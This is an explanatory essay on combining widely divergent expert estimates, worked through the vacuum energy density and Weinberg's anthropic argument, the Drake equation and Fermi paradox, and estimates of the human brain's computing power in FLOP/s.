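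The measurement shows that something, which astronomers call dark energy, is speeding up the expansion, but it doesn't show that dark energy is vacuum energy. Vacuum energy would keep a constant density, but recent data suggest that the density of dark energy may be changing. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that a large galaxy survey combined with the afterglow of the Big Bang favours a changing density at 3.1 sigma. If the density were constant, a result this strong would occur by chance about once in 500 times. Adding supernovae gives between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports further evidence from a new catalogue, but the result was still unconfirmed in November, when Schilling reviewed it in *Dark energy could be fading* (2026).

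Such a change would alter the measured density by much less than an order of magnitude, but it would matter more for interpreting the measurement. If dark energy is something other than vacuum energy, 10^-47 GeV⁴ is only an upper limit on the size of the vacuum's energy density, and zero is again possible. Martin notes that the calculated densities would still be far too high.

### Weinberg's argument from galaxies

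In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg estimated the constant without calculating the energy of any field. Galaxies formed when slightly denser regions of the early universe stopped expanding and collapsed under their own gravity. Matter thins out as space expands, but vacuum energy doesn't, so it eventually dominates and prevents further collapse. If it had dominated too early, there would be no galaxies, and so no stars, planets or observers.

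For a simple spherical region, the condition for collapse is

vacuum density < (500/729) × ρ × δ³

where ρ is the average density of matter when the first atoms formed, about a billion times its present value, and δ is the fraction by which the region was denser than average. A region that was 0.5% denser can collapse only if the vacuum density is below about 86 times the present density of matter. For a region that was 1% denser, the limit is eight times higher.

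Weinberg's rule of thumb is that the vacuum cannot be much denser than matter was when the earliest galaxies formed. The density of matter at redshift z was (1 + z)³ times its present value, so galaxies at redshift 5 imply a limit of about 200 times the present matter density, or about 90 times the measured vacuum density. *Dark Matter and The Anthropic Principle* puts the original 1987 limit two to three orders of magnitude above the measured value. Weinberg thought this was "not good enough", though much better than missing by 120 orders of magnitude.

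The improved version, *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* by Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, appeared in early 1998, just before the supernova results. It assumes many regions or universes with different vacuum densities, and calculates how likely a typical astronomer in any of them would be to measure each density. That probability is the density's starting probability multiplied by the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies at that density, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

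Although the estimates spanned 120 orders of magnitude, Martel and colleagues had a physical reason to use a prior that was uniform in density. The densities that allow galaxies to form are tiny by the standards of particle physics, and no known law makes zero special, so there is no reason to expect the probability to change sharply near zero. They compare this with Antarctic ice, where there is no reason to expect temperatures to cluster around zero degrees Fahrenheit. A log-uniform prior would have put most of its probability very close to zero.

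If every vacuum density up to 200 times the present density of matter were equally likely, the chance of one as low as the measured value would be about 1%. Counting galaxies raises the chance because few galaxies form when the vacuum is dense. Weinberg puts it at 5% to 12%, depending on how uneven the early universe was. Martel and colleagues calculated the vacuum density that would put our universe at the median. If observers need a clump of matter about the size of the bright inner part of a large galaxy, that density is 6.1 times the density of matter. It is about 12 times if a small star cluster is enough, and 4 times if observers need a small group of galaxies. The measured ratio of 2.3 is below all three.

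### Objections to the argument

Galaxies exist, so the vacuum density must be low enough to allow them. This limit holds whether or not there are other universes. But the argument explains why the density is low only if there are many universes in which it varies, and nobody has observed another one. Weinberg compared the vacuum density with the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is right for liquid water. That distance would be astonishing if the Earth were the only planet, but it is unsurprising because there are many planets at many distances.

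Even if other universes exist, their number may be infinite, and then there is no unique way to define what is typical. De Simone, Guth and colleagues explain in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) that the predicted distribution depends on how the calculation limits an infinite volume of space. Garriga and Vilenkin also challenged the uniform prior, describing a field that would make some vacuum densities much more common than others within the narrow range that allows galaxies. Weinberg replied that a large class of fields would give a nearly uniform prior, so whether the uniform prior holds depends on which kind of field exists.

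The argument also assumes that only the vacuum density varies. Because the limit depends on δ³, a universe whose early fluctuations were ten times larger could form galaxies with a vacuum 1,000 times as dense. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* concludes that if both quantities can vary, each is about two orders of magnitude below its most likely value.

Critics have also complained that such arguments predict nothing. *Anthropic predictions* replies that they make statistical predictions, which observations can contradict, and that this one predicted a nonzero constant well before astronomers found it. Weinberg recalls that galaxy counts in the 1980s seemed to contradict the argument by suggesting a vacuum share of only about 10%, which physicists considered too low for it to explain. The supernova results reversed that conclusion, but they support the argument only modestly,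 because it gave the observed value a 5% to 12% chance.

### Why averaging had no justification

Averaging works well for repeated measurements of one quantity, such as readings from ten thermometers in a room, because independent errors partly cancel. The vacuum estimates are instead conditional. Each says that if known physics holds up to energy M and nothing cancels the result, the density is M⁴/(16π²). One physicist could accept every row of the table without contradiction, since each row assumes a different M. The geometric mean of the four estimates is about 10^80 times the measured density. Leaving out the estimate based on the electron's mass raises it to about 10^96, so the average depends mostly on which rows someone chose to include.

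The errors also had a common cause. Every cutoff calculation left out whatever makes the real density small, so all the results were too high, and any average of them would be too high as well.

Weighting the assumptions would have been more useful. Suppose that in 1997 a physicist gave a 90% probability to an exact cancellation, 5% to Weinberg's explanation and 5% to anything else, and gave no weight to the calculations without cancellation because observations had already ruled them out. The combined forecast would have been that the density was probably zero, with at least a 5% chance that it was positive and within about 200 times the density of matter. If dark energy is vacuum energy, the 1998 measurement rules out an exact cancellation. How the physicist should then divide the probability between Weinberg's explanation and the rest depends on how strongly each predicted the measured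 value, which nobody can calculate for explanations that haven't been thought of yet.

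## The number of civilizations in the galaxy

Published estimates of how many detectable civilizations our galaxy contains range from 3 × 10^-4 to 10^8, more than 11 orders of magnitude. The lowest implies one civilization per 3,300 galaxies like ours, and the highest implies one per 3,000 stars or so. No measurement has settled the question the way supernova observations settled the density of dark energy. But the estimates are products of the same few factors, so an analyst can combine experts' views on each factor instead of averaging their final answers.

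### The Drake equation

The factors come from a formula that the American radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The table explains each factor and gives the range that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, consider realistic.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
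| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Fraction of habitable planets where life starts | Almost 0 to almost 1 |
| f_i | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they remain detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

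N is an expected number, so it can be less than one. The chance that the galaxy contains no civilization is about e^(−N), which is 3.7 × 10^-44 when N is 100. Sandberg and colleagues found that 64% of published estimates are above 100, yet astronomers have seen no sign of another civilization. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. A popular explanation is that almost all civilizations destroy themselves. The proportion would have to be very high, because if 10,000 civilizations arose and 99% destroyed themselves, 100 would remain.

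### Multiplying distributions instead of best guesses

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from multiplying best guesses. In their toy example, the chance that a civilization arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, and multiplying the nine guesses gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations, which makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible.

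The alternative is to multiply the whole distributions. A computer draws a random value for each of the nine factors, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The average is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But the median is only about 9, and about a quarter of the draws give less than 1. The probability that the galaxy is empty is 21%. The correct way to calculate this probability is to average e^(−N) over the possible values of N, which can give a vastly larger result than e^(−N) at the average N.

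Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* gives a simpler example. Suppose God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

### Resampling the published factors

Averaging the published answers would not have removed the paradox. The lowest and highest have an arithmetic mean of 50 million and a geometric mean of about 170, and at either value an empty galaxy is almost impossible. Sandberg and colleagues instead collected the published values for each factor. They drew one value at random for each of the seven factors, often from seven different authors, and multiplied them. After many repetitions, the mean of N was 53 million and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below 1 and 10% were below 10^-10, a value at which we would probably be alone in the observable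 universe.

This method in effect makes a separate linear pool for each factor, so it pairs values that no single author would combine. That is a problem if authors define the factors differently. Sandberg and colleagues note that much of the disagreement about n_e comes from which requirements belong in n_e and which in f_l. Suppose one author counts a rare condition in n_e, at 10^-12, and sets f_l to 1, while another does the reverse. Both get a product of 10^-12. Resampling gives 10^-24 a quarter of the time, which counts the condition twice, and 1 another quarter of the time, which leaves it out.

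The low results also depend on a few very low published values. Sandberg and colleagues tested how much their figures varied with the selection of estimates and found that the 10% chance of being alone in the observable universe could have been anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. A critic traced six of the lowest values to their sources and found that four were misreported, for instance because the original figure was for a different quantity.

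The spread of published values is an unreliable measure of uncertainty for other reasons too. Authors may copy one another's figures, which would make the spread too narrow. Sandberg and colleagues think most authors are overconfident and that the true uncertainty is much wider than 11 orders of magnitude.

### An uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude

For their main estimate, Sandberg and colleagues therefore judged for themselves how much scientists know about each factor. They gave six factors log-uniform distributions over the ranges in the table. For the fraction of habitable planets where life starts, they used

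f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt)

where V is the volume of suitable material on a planet, t is the time available, and λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time. The product λVt is the average number of times life would start on a planet.

Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty in t at about three orders of magnitude. They put the uncertainty in V at 20 or more, because the right chemistry might need thin films or unusual concentrations of ingredients. For λ, their guide was a calculation that a medium-sized protein folding at random would take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to reach the right shape. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected those that do, but the first molecules of life had not undergone such selection. They took 200 orders of magnitude as a cautious figure for the uncertainty in λVt, and gave it a lognormal distribution with a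 standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They said it was "highly unclear" where to centre the distribution and chose a median of one, which they considered optimistic about life arising.

The fraction of habitable planets where life starts, f_l, cannot exceed one, so its distribution has two peaks, one near one and the other near zero. The resulting mean of N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy, is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that N is below 1 and a 38% chance that it is below 10^-10.

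The 52% comes almost entirely from the life factor. In the half of cases where life starts easily, the other six factors bring N below 1 only about 10% of the time. In the other half, N is below 1 about 94% of the time, which makes the overall average 52%. Even when Sandberg and colleagues set the other six factors to the most optimistic published values, the chance of N being below 1 was 41%.

### The width and the centre

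The software company Lumina, which rebuilt the model, called the range for the origin of life implausibly large. The next table gives the results for other widths of this range, with its median still at one and the other factors unchanged.

| Standard deviation of λVt, in orders of magnitude | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | Under 1% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
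| 20 | 48% | 25% |
| 50 | 52% | 39% (published figure: 38%) |
| 100 | 54% | 45% |

The chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty changes fairly little with the width of the distribution, but the chance that we are alone in the observable universe depends heavily on it. More uncertainty always makes it more likely here that we are alone, because the upper half of the distribution is capped at one and only the lower half can spread.

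The width probably also explains why others could not reproduce the published figures. Lumina got 48% instead of 52%, and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) reports 48% for the galaxy and 26% for the observable universe. These results follow if 50 is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude.

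The choice of centre matters even more. Raising the median of λVt by 50 orders of magnitude would reduce the chance that N is below 1 to 23%, and lowering it by the same amount would increase the chance to 84%. Each shift is only one standard deviation, and Sandberg and colleagues had no evidence for any particular centre. They also described a second version of the life factor, with separate ranges for λ, V and t, which Lumina found also gives 84%. When Lumina instead fixed f_l at 16%, the chance was 17%.

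### Other ways to represent ignorance

In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis (2024) defend the two peaks that Lumina considers a flaw. They borrow an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone drops an unknown chemical into many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, because dissolving in half would require finely balanced conditions. Kipping and Lewis treat civilizations as a population with births and deaths. If x is the birth rate per empty site divided by the death rate per occupied site, the fraction of sites that are occupied is x/(1 + x). For this fraction to be between 10% and 90%, x must be between 1/9 and 9, a range of less than two orders of magnitude. A log-uniform distribution for x over a much wider range therefore puts most of the probability on a nearly empty or a nearly full galaxy.

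However, a log-uniform prior needs a lower limit, and the result depends on that limit. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, considers a limit based on the number of possible states of the observable universe, which puts the smallest chance of intelligence per planet at about 10^(−10^122). The prior probability of aliens in the observable universe is then about 10^−122, and no observation could overcome it, because a hallucination or fraud would always be a more likely explanation.

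Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If each has a 50% chance of being met, 10 conditions give a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and 100 conditions give about 10^-30. Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of the number of conditions should spread probability evenly over its logarithm, which means spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm of the final probability. With a lower limit based on the number of possible genomes, Lacki gets an 18% chance that other intelligent life exists in the observable universe. Other assumptions give 1.4% to 47%. Sandberg and colleagues also tried to represent ignorance carefully, but their main estimate implies a chance of about 62%, which makes other intelligent life more likely than not.

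### What the silence adds

So far, Sandberg and colleagues' estimates leave out the fact that astronomers have found nobody. To include it, they weighted each value of N by the chance of finding nothing if that value is correct. If a search would detect any civilization within a distance d, for example, that chance is

P(no detection | N) = e^(−(4π/3) × d³ × N/V)

where V is now the volume of the galaxy. (Sandberg and colleagues print one minus this expression, which is the chance of a detection.) They considered four observations:

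| What astronomers have not found | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 10^-10 | Median of f_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 52% | 38% | 0.64 |
| A civilization among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 |
| A civilization within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10^-6 |
| A civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight, among 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^-19 |
| Settlers from elsewhere in our galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^-38 |

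Radio searches have covered too little of the galaxy to change the answer much. The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence if civilizations tend to spread, because most estimates suggest that settling the galaxy would take around 10 million years, far less than its age. But this row is the least secure, since it assumes that interstellar travel is practical and that settlers would be noticeable. Lumina could not reproduce this row. If there is a 10% chance that astronomers would have missed the settlers however many there were, the 99.6% falls to about 90%.

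The update changes the factors by very different amounts. The median of f_l falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median of L falls by a factor of two at most. If every factor has a lognormal distribution and new evidence lowers the logarithm of their product by Δ, the expected fall in the logarithm of factor i is

Δ × σᵢ² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where σᵢ is the factor's standard deviation in orders of magnitude. The variance is 2,500 for λVt and about 5 for L. If the product turned out to be ten orders of magnitude lower than expected, λVt would account for almost all of that, and L would fall by only about 5%.

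The economist Robin Hanson proposed that a "Great Filter", one or more very unlikely steps, stops matter from developing into civilizations that spread through space. If the filter is still ahead of us, humanity will probably not get past it. Because the probability of life arising is so uncertain, Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the unlikely step is probably behind us, and that the lack of any sign of other civilizations is only weak evidence of future extinction. This conclusion can reverse if the uncertainty about the past steps is less than seven orders of magnitude. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the premise that evolution had to pass through very improbable steps.

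### Factors that rise and fall together

Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as independent. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, had already shown that this assumption can reverse a conclusion. They split the path to a civilization visible across the universe into three probabilities: that a planet develops simple life, that simple life leads to a civilization like ours, and that such a civilization becomes visible everywhere. They then asked what discovering simple life on another planet would imply about the third probability.

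With independent priors, whether uniform or log-uniform, the discovery is bad news. It makes the first step look easy, so one of the later steps must be hard if we are to explain the silence. But the laws of nature might favour complexity at every level or at none. Verendel and Häggström represented this by making all three probabilities equal, with a log-uniform prior from 10^-100 to 1. The same discovery then raises the expected chance of the third step. They call perfect correlation too extreme, but relaxing it slightly gives the same result. Sandberg and colleagues tested two sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilize whole regions, and found that they changed the results only modestly.

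### Whether our own existence is evidence

Life started at least once, on Earth. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this is not evidence of how easily life starts, since anyone who asks must live on a planet where it did. Whitmire (2025) replies in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* that evidence still counts after it is known. Someone who has seen a coin land heads ten times should compare how probable that result was with a fair coin and with a two-headed one, even though it is now certain.

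Baak and Snoek apply this reply to the Drake equation. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which is 5% when n is 0.051. They discard values of n below 0.051 because those would make our own existence too unlikely. This reduces the chance that n is below 1 from 26% to 2.4%. The chance that the expected number in our galaxy is below 1 falls only from 48% to 32%.

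*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) derives essentially the same formula by a different route, but it counts suitable sites in the whole universe, and light from most of it may never have reached us. Lacki assumes that the universe is practically infinite, in which case someone was bound to exist somewhere even if life is extraordinarily rare. Baak and Snoek's 2.4% therefore depends on counting only the part of the universe that we can see.

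### New evidence on the origin of life

Life also started early on Earth, which might mean that it starts easily. In 2002, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95% confidence that life starts on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. Brewer objected in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) that this result came largely from their uniform prior, which assigns 99.9% probability to fractions above 1 in 1,000.

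Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, avoids a prior on the rate by comparing only two hypotheses, that life starts fast or slowly relative to the lifespan of the Earth's biosphere. The calculation allows for the possibility that intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, so that only planets with an early start produce anyone to study the question. For an early enough start, the evidence favours fast over slow by at least

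T ÷ (2t)

where T is the total lifespan of the biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. A recent genetic study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which makes t about 0.2 billion years and the odds 13 to 1. Fossils alone had given less than 4 to 1.

If Sandberg and colleagues' two peaks stand for the two hypotheses, odds of 13 to 1 would reduce the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to about 16%, and the chance that it is below 10^-10 from 38% to about 6%. Kipping warns that the new date may turn out to be wrong and that planets like the Earth may themselves be rare. We also cannot use the evidence to distinguish a slow rate from an extremely slow one, because if life was very unlikely to start but did so anyway, it could have started at almost any time, whether the odds against it were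 a million to one or 10^100 to one.

Laboratory work bears more directly on the lower tail. Many scientists think that life began with RNA molecules that copied other RNA, but the previously known copiers were 150 to 300 units long, and there are about 10^90 possible sequences of 150 units. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) describe a copier with only 45 units, a length with about 10^27 possible sequences. The team estimates that about one random sequence in 10^16 folds into this type of copier. At that rate, a quarter of a milligram of random RNA of this length would contain one.

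The molecule can copy itself and make the complementary strand it needs as a template, but it has done these in separate experiments, each with a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, considers the case for such copiers very strong. But nobody has yet shown RNA replicating over many generations without them, which probably had to happen first. Life also had to get from RNA to the genetic system cells use now, a step that Sandberg and colleagues include in their uncertainty. The discovery therefore weakens the case for a tail as long as 200 orders of magnitude without showing where the tail should end. If the standard deviation were 10 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would fall to 10%, but the chance that N is below 1 would still be 41%.

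## The computing power of the human brain

Published estimates of the computing power needed to do what a human brain does range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. (FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions, that a computer does per second.) This range is wider than the one for civilizations in the galaxy, but less of it is real disagreement, because many of the authors were answering different questions.

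### Emulating a brain and matching its performance

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what it would take to emulate a human brain, which means simulating its parts closely enough that the whole behaves like the original. Their answer depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons (nerve cells) | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their electrical pulses | 10^18 |
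| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Chemistry within each cell | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Although these figures span 28 orders of magnitude, one person could accept every row, just as a physicist could accept every row in the table of vacuum energies. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to think that the necessary level of detail was between the electrical pulses and the cell chemistry, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

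Other researchers have asked how much computing power a machine would need to perform the same tasks as a brain, by any method. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated about 10^14 calculations per second. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that the figure was below 10^15. Drexler and Sandberg, who worked together on the Fermi paradox, gave figures at least 1,000 times apart because Drexler was estimating what it takes to match the brain's performance and Sandberg what it takes to emulate the brain.

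Simulating every part of a computer chip can take far more computation than the chip performs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives the example of the V100, an Nvidia AI chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Simulating every transistor at every tick, at one FLOP each, would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs only about 10^14 FLOP/s, so someone who did not understand it and estimated its power by counting transistors would be too high by a factor of about 200,000.

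The computing power needed to emulate the brain is an upper limit on what is needed to match its performance, because a successful emulation would do everything the brain does. The true requirement could be far lower, so it makes no sense to average estimates of it with estimates of the upper limit.

### Counting the signals between neurons

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, investigated the question for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. He looked for an amount of computing power that would be enough for any mental task a human brain can perform, given the right software. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to working out how many bricks could replace a steel bridge. Studying the bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough without showing the smallest number that would work.

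Carlsmith used four methods and gave the most weight to one that counts signals. Neurons communicate by electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the connection to another neuron, it slightly raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. A simple model represents this as one addition, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOPs in case the details matter more:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike = FLOP/s

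Low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

High: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

The model must also calculate when each neuron fires. Allowing between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons gives the same range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within this range too. He also thought other signals, such as hormones and electric fields, would add little because they are mostly slower, less precise or less common. He describes his low and high values as "neither principled nor fully independent".

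The low and high ends of the range combine all the low values and all the high values, respectively. If the three factors in the formula were independent, and each equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, their product would have about a 65% chance of being within a factor of five of 10^15.

Earlier authors often assumed that neurons fire 10 to 100 times a second or more. Carlsmith's lower rate comes mainly from a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Most published estimates of this type, which range from about 10^12 to 10^17, multiply the same factors and differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because a flaw in the approach would affect them all.

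The approach's estimate also depends on how often the model has to update each synapse. Carlsmith counts operations only when a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse 1,000 times a second, which takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

Neurons could also be more complicated than Carlsmith's model assumes. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. When the team removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network was enough. Carlsmith gave the result limited weight because it was new and the team thought a smaller network might do the same job.

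Other evidence suggests that even 10^13 is more than enough. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons show that their activity varies along only about ten dimensions, so a model might be able to summarize whole groups of cells.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Carlsmith's second method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, then scales up. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre carries a signal about edges and motion in one patch of the image ten times a second, and that each signal takes 100 calculations. This gives 10^9 calculations per second for the retina.

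The brain has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. The choice between these scaling factors can therefore change the answer a thousandfold.

More recent neural networks predict the spikes that the retina's output cells produce. They use about 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, which is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Part of the gap may exist because Moravec estimated the computation needed to find edges and motion, while the newer models reproduce the cells' signals. The confusion between performance and emulation can arise even within one method. Moravec also left out several of the retina's functions, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different levels of light.

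Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so the program would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. Carlsmith then multiplied this by 10, 100 or 1,000 to allow for ways people were still better at the task, and guessed what share of the brain the task uses.

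| Starting point | FLOP/s for that part | Scaling factor | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, edges and motion | 10^9 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, predicted spikes | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, low | 10^11 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Visual cortex, middle | 10^12 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| Visual cortex, high | 10^13 | 3,000 to 30,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

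The results for the visual cortex overlap with those from counting spikes but do little to confirm them. Carlsmith says he "basically just pulled" the highest multiplier "out of thin air". The share of the brain that recognizes images may not be a meaningful quantity, because the visual cortex also responds to movement, expectations and an animal's sense of where it is.

### The energy limit

The third method uses a principle of physics named after Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy:

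E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At the brain's temperature of about 310 K, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they calculate. For example, adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, which erases at least eight. An ideal computer running on the brain's power supply could therefore perform at most about 10^21 such additions per second. Existing designs for digital multiplication erase about 500 bits per operation, which would lower the limit to 10^19.

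This doesn't strictly limit the computing power needed to match a brain. The brain may not use anything like FLOPs, and in theory a computer can do any calculation while erasing almost nothing, if it keeps enough information to reverse each step. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that one FLOP can replace whatever useful work the brain does for each bit it erases.

Carlsmith found that assumption plausible, mainly because the brain uses far more energy than the physical minimum. A spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase a bit. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second. If it needs at least one molecule for every operation that a FLOP could replace, about 10^20 FLOP/s would be enough. This argument depends on how efficient biology is likely to be,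 and hardly at all on Landauer's principle.

Emulation estimates such as 10^25 FLOP/s don't conflict with this limit. Simulating a physical process in detail can take far more operations than the process carries out, and the computer running the simulation can use much more power than a brain.

### Comparing communication

Carlsmith briefly discussed a fourth method, which compares how fast brains and computers move information. It assumes that a well-designed system balances communication and calculation. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If the chip is at least as good at calculation as at communication, relative to the brain, then the brain's equivalent is 10^14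 FLOP/s or less.

Comparing memory gives a very different answer. If each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts used another measure of communication, the number of links per second that a computer can follow through a large network. It counted each spike at a synapse as following one link, and estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight supercomputers performed roughly 500 to 600 FLOPs for every link they followed. If the brain has the same ratio, which is unknown, its computing power is 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

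### Weighing the arguments

Instead of averaging these results, Carlsmith considered how convincing each argument was and what would have to be true for its answer to be too high or too low. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

These two statements are points on a single probability distribution for the minimum requirement. The argument that 10^17 is enough matters only if the argument that 10^15 is enough is wrong. If the 10^15 argument is sound, averaging the two would raise the estimate for no reason.

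Carlsmith gave more detailed probabilities for a narrower question, how much computing power it would take to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| Above 10^21 | 5% |

His median was around 10^15. The arithmetic mean is at least 5 × 10^19, or 50,000 times the median, because the last row alone contributes that much. Someone who wants to know whether a particular computer is powerful enough should ignore the mean and look up the probability that the requirement is below that computer's speed.

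The probabilities depend partly on whom Carlsmith consulted. He spoke to more than 30 experts but didn't try to make them representative, and he warns that the selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower requirements. Some were recommended by other interviewees, and all had to be willing to discuss the question. The project grew out of arguments by the AI researcher Dario Amodei, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, who had suggested versions of the first two methods. The participants in the workshop that favoured 10^18 to 10^25 were also a selected group, because they were people interested in emulation.

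Suppose this bias led Carlsmith to put ten percentage points too much probability on values below 10^15 and ten too few on values from 10^17 to 10^21. Correcting it would raise his median to about 10^16, if the probability within each row is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The bias would have to be much larger for the correction to bring his median close to the emulation estimates.

The experts also disagreed about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that anything can be left out. With so little evidence either way, an expert's starting point largely determines their estimate. Carlsmith leans towards simple models. He accepts that the computing requirement could be very high, but doesn't treat ignorance about the brain as evidence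 that it is.

### What an average would have given

The geometric mean of the published extremes, 10^12 and 10^28, is 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times Carlsmith's median of 10^15. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems use, so Carlsmith's median equals about one H100 and the geometric mean about 100,000. Matching Carlsmith's median with V100s, an earlier Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, would cost about $100,000, and matching the geometric mean would cost about $10 billion.

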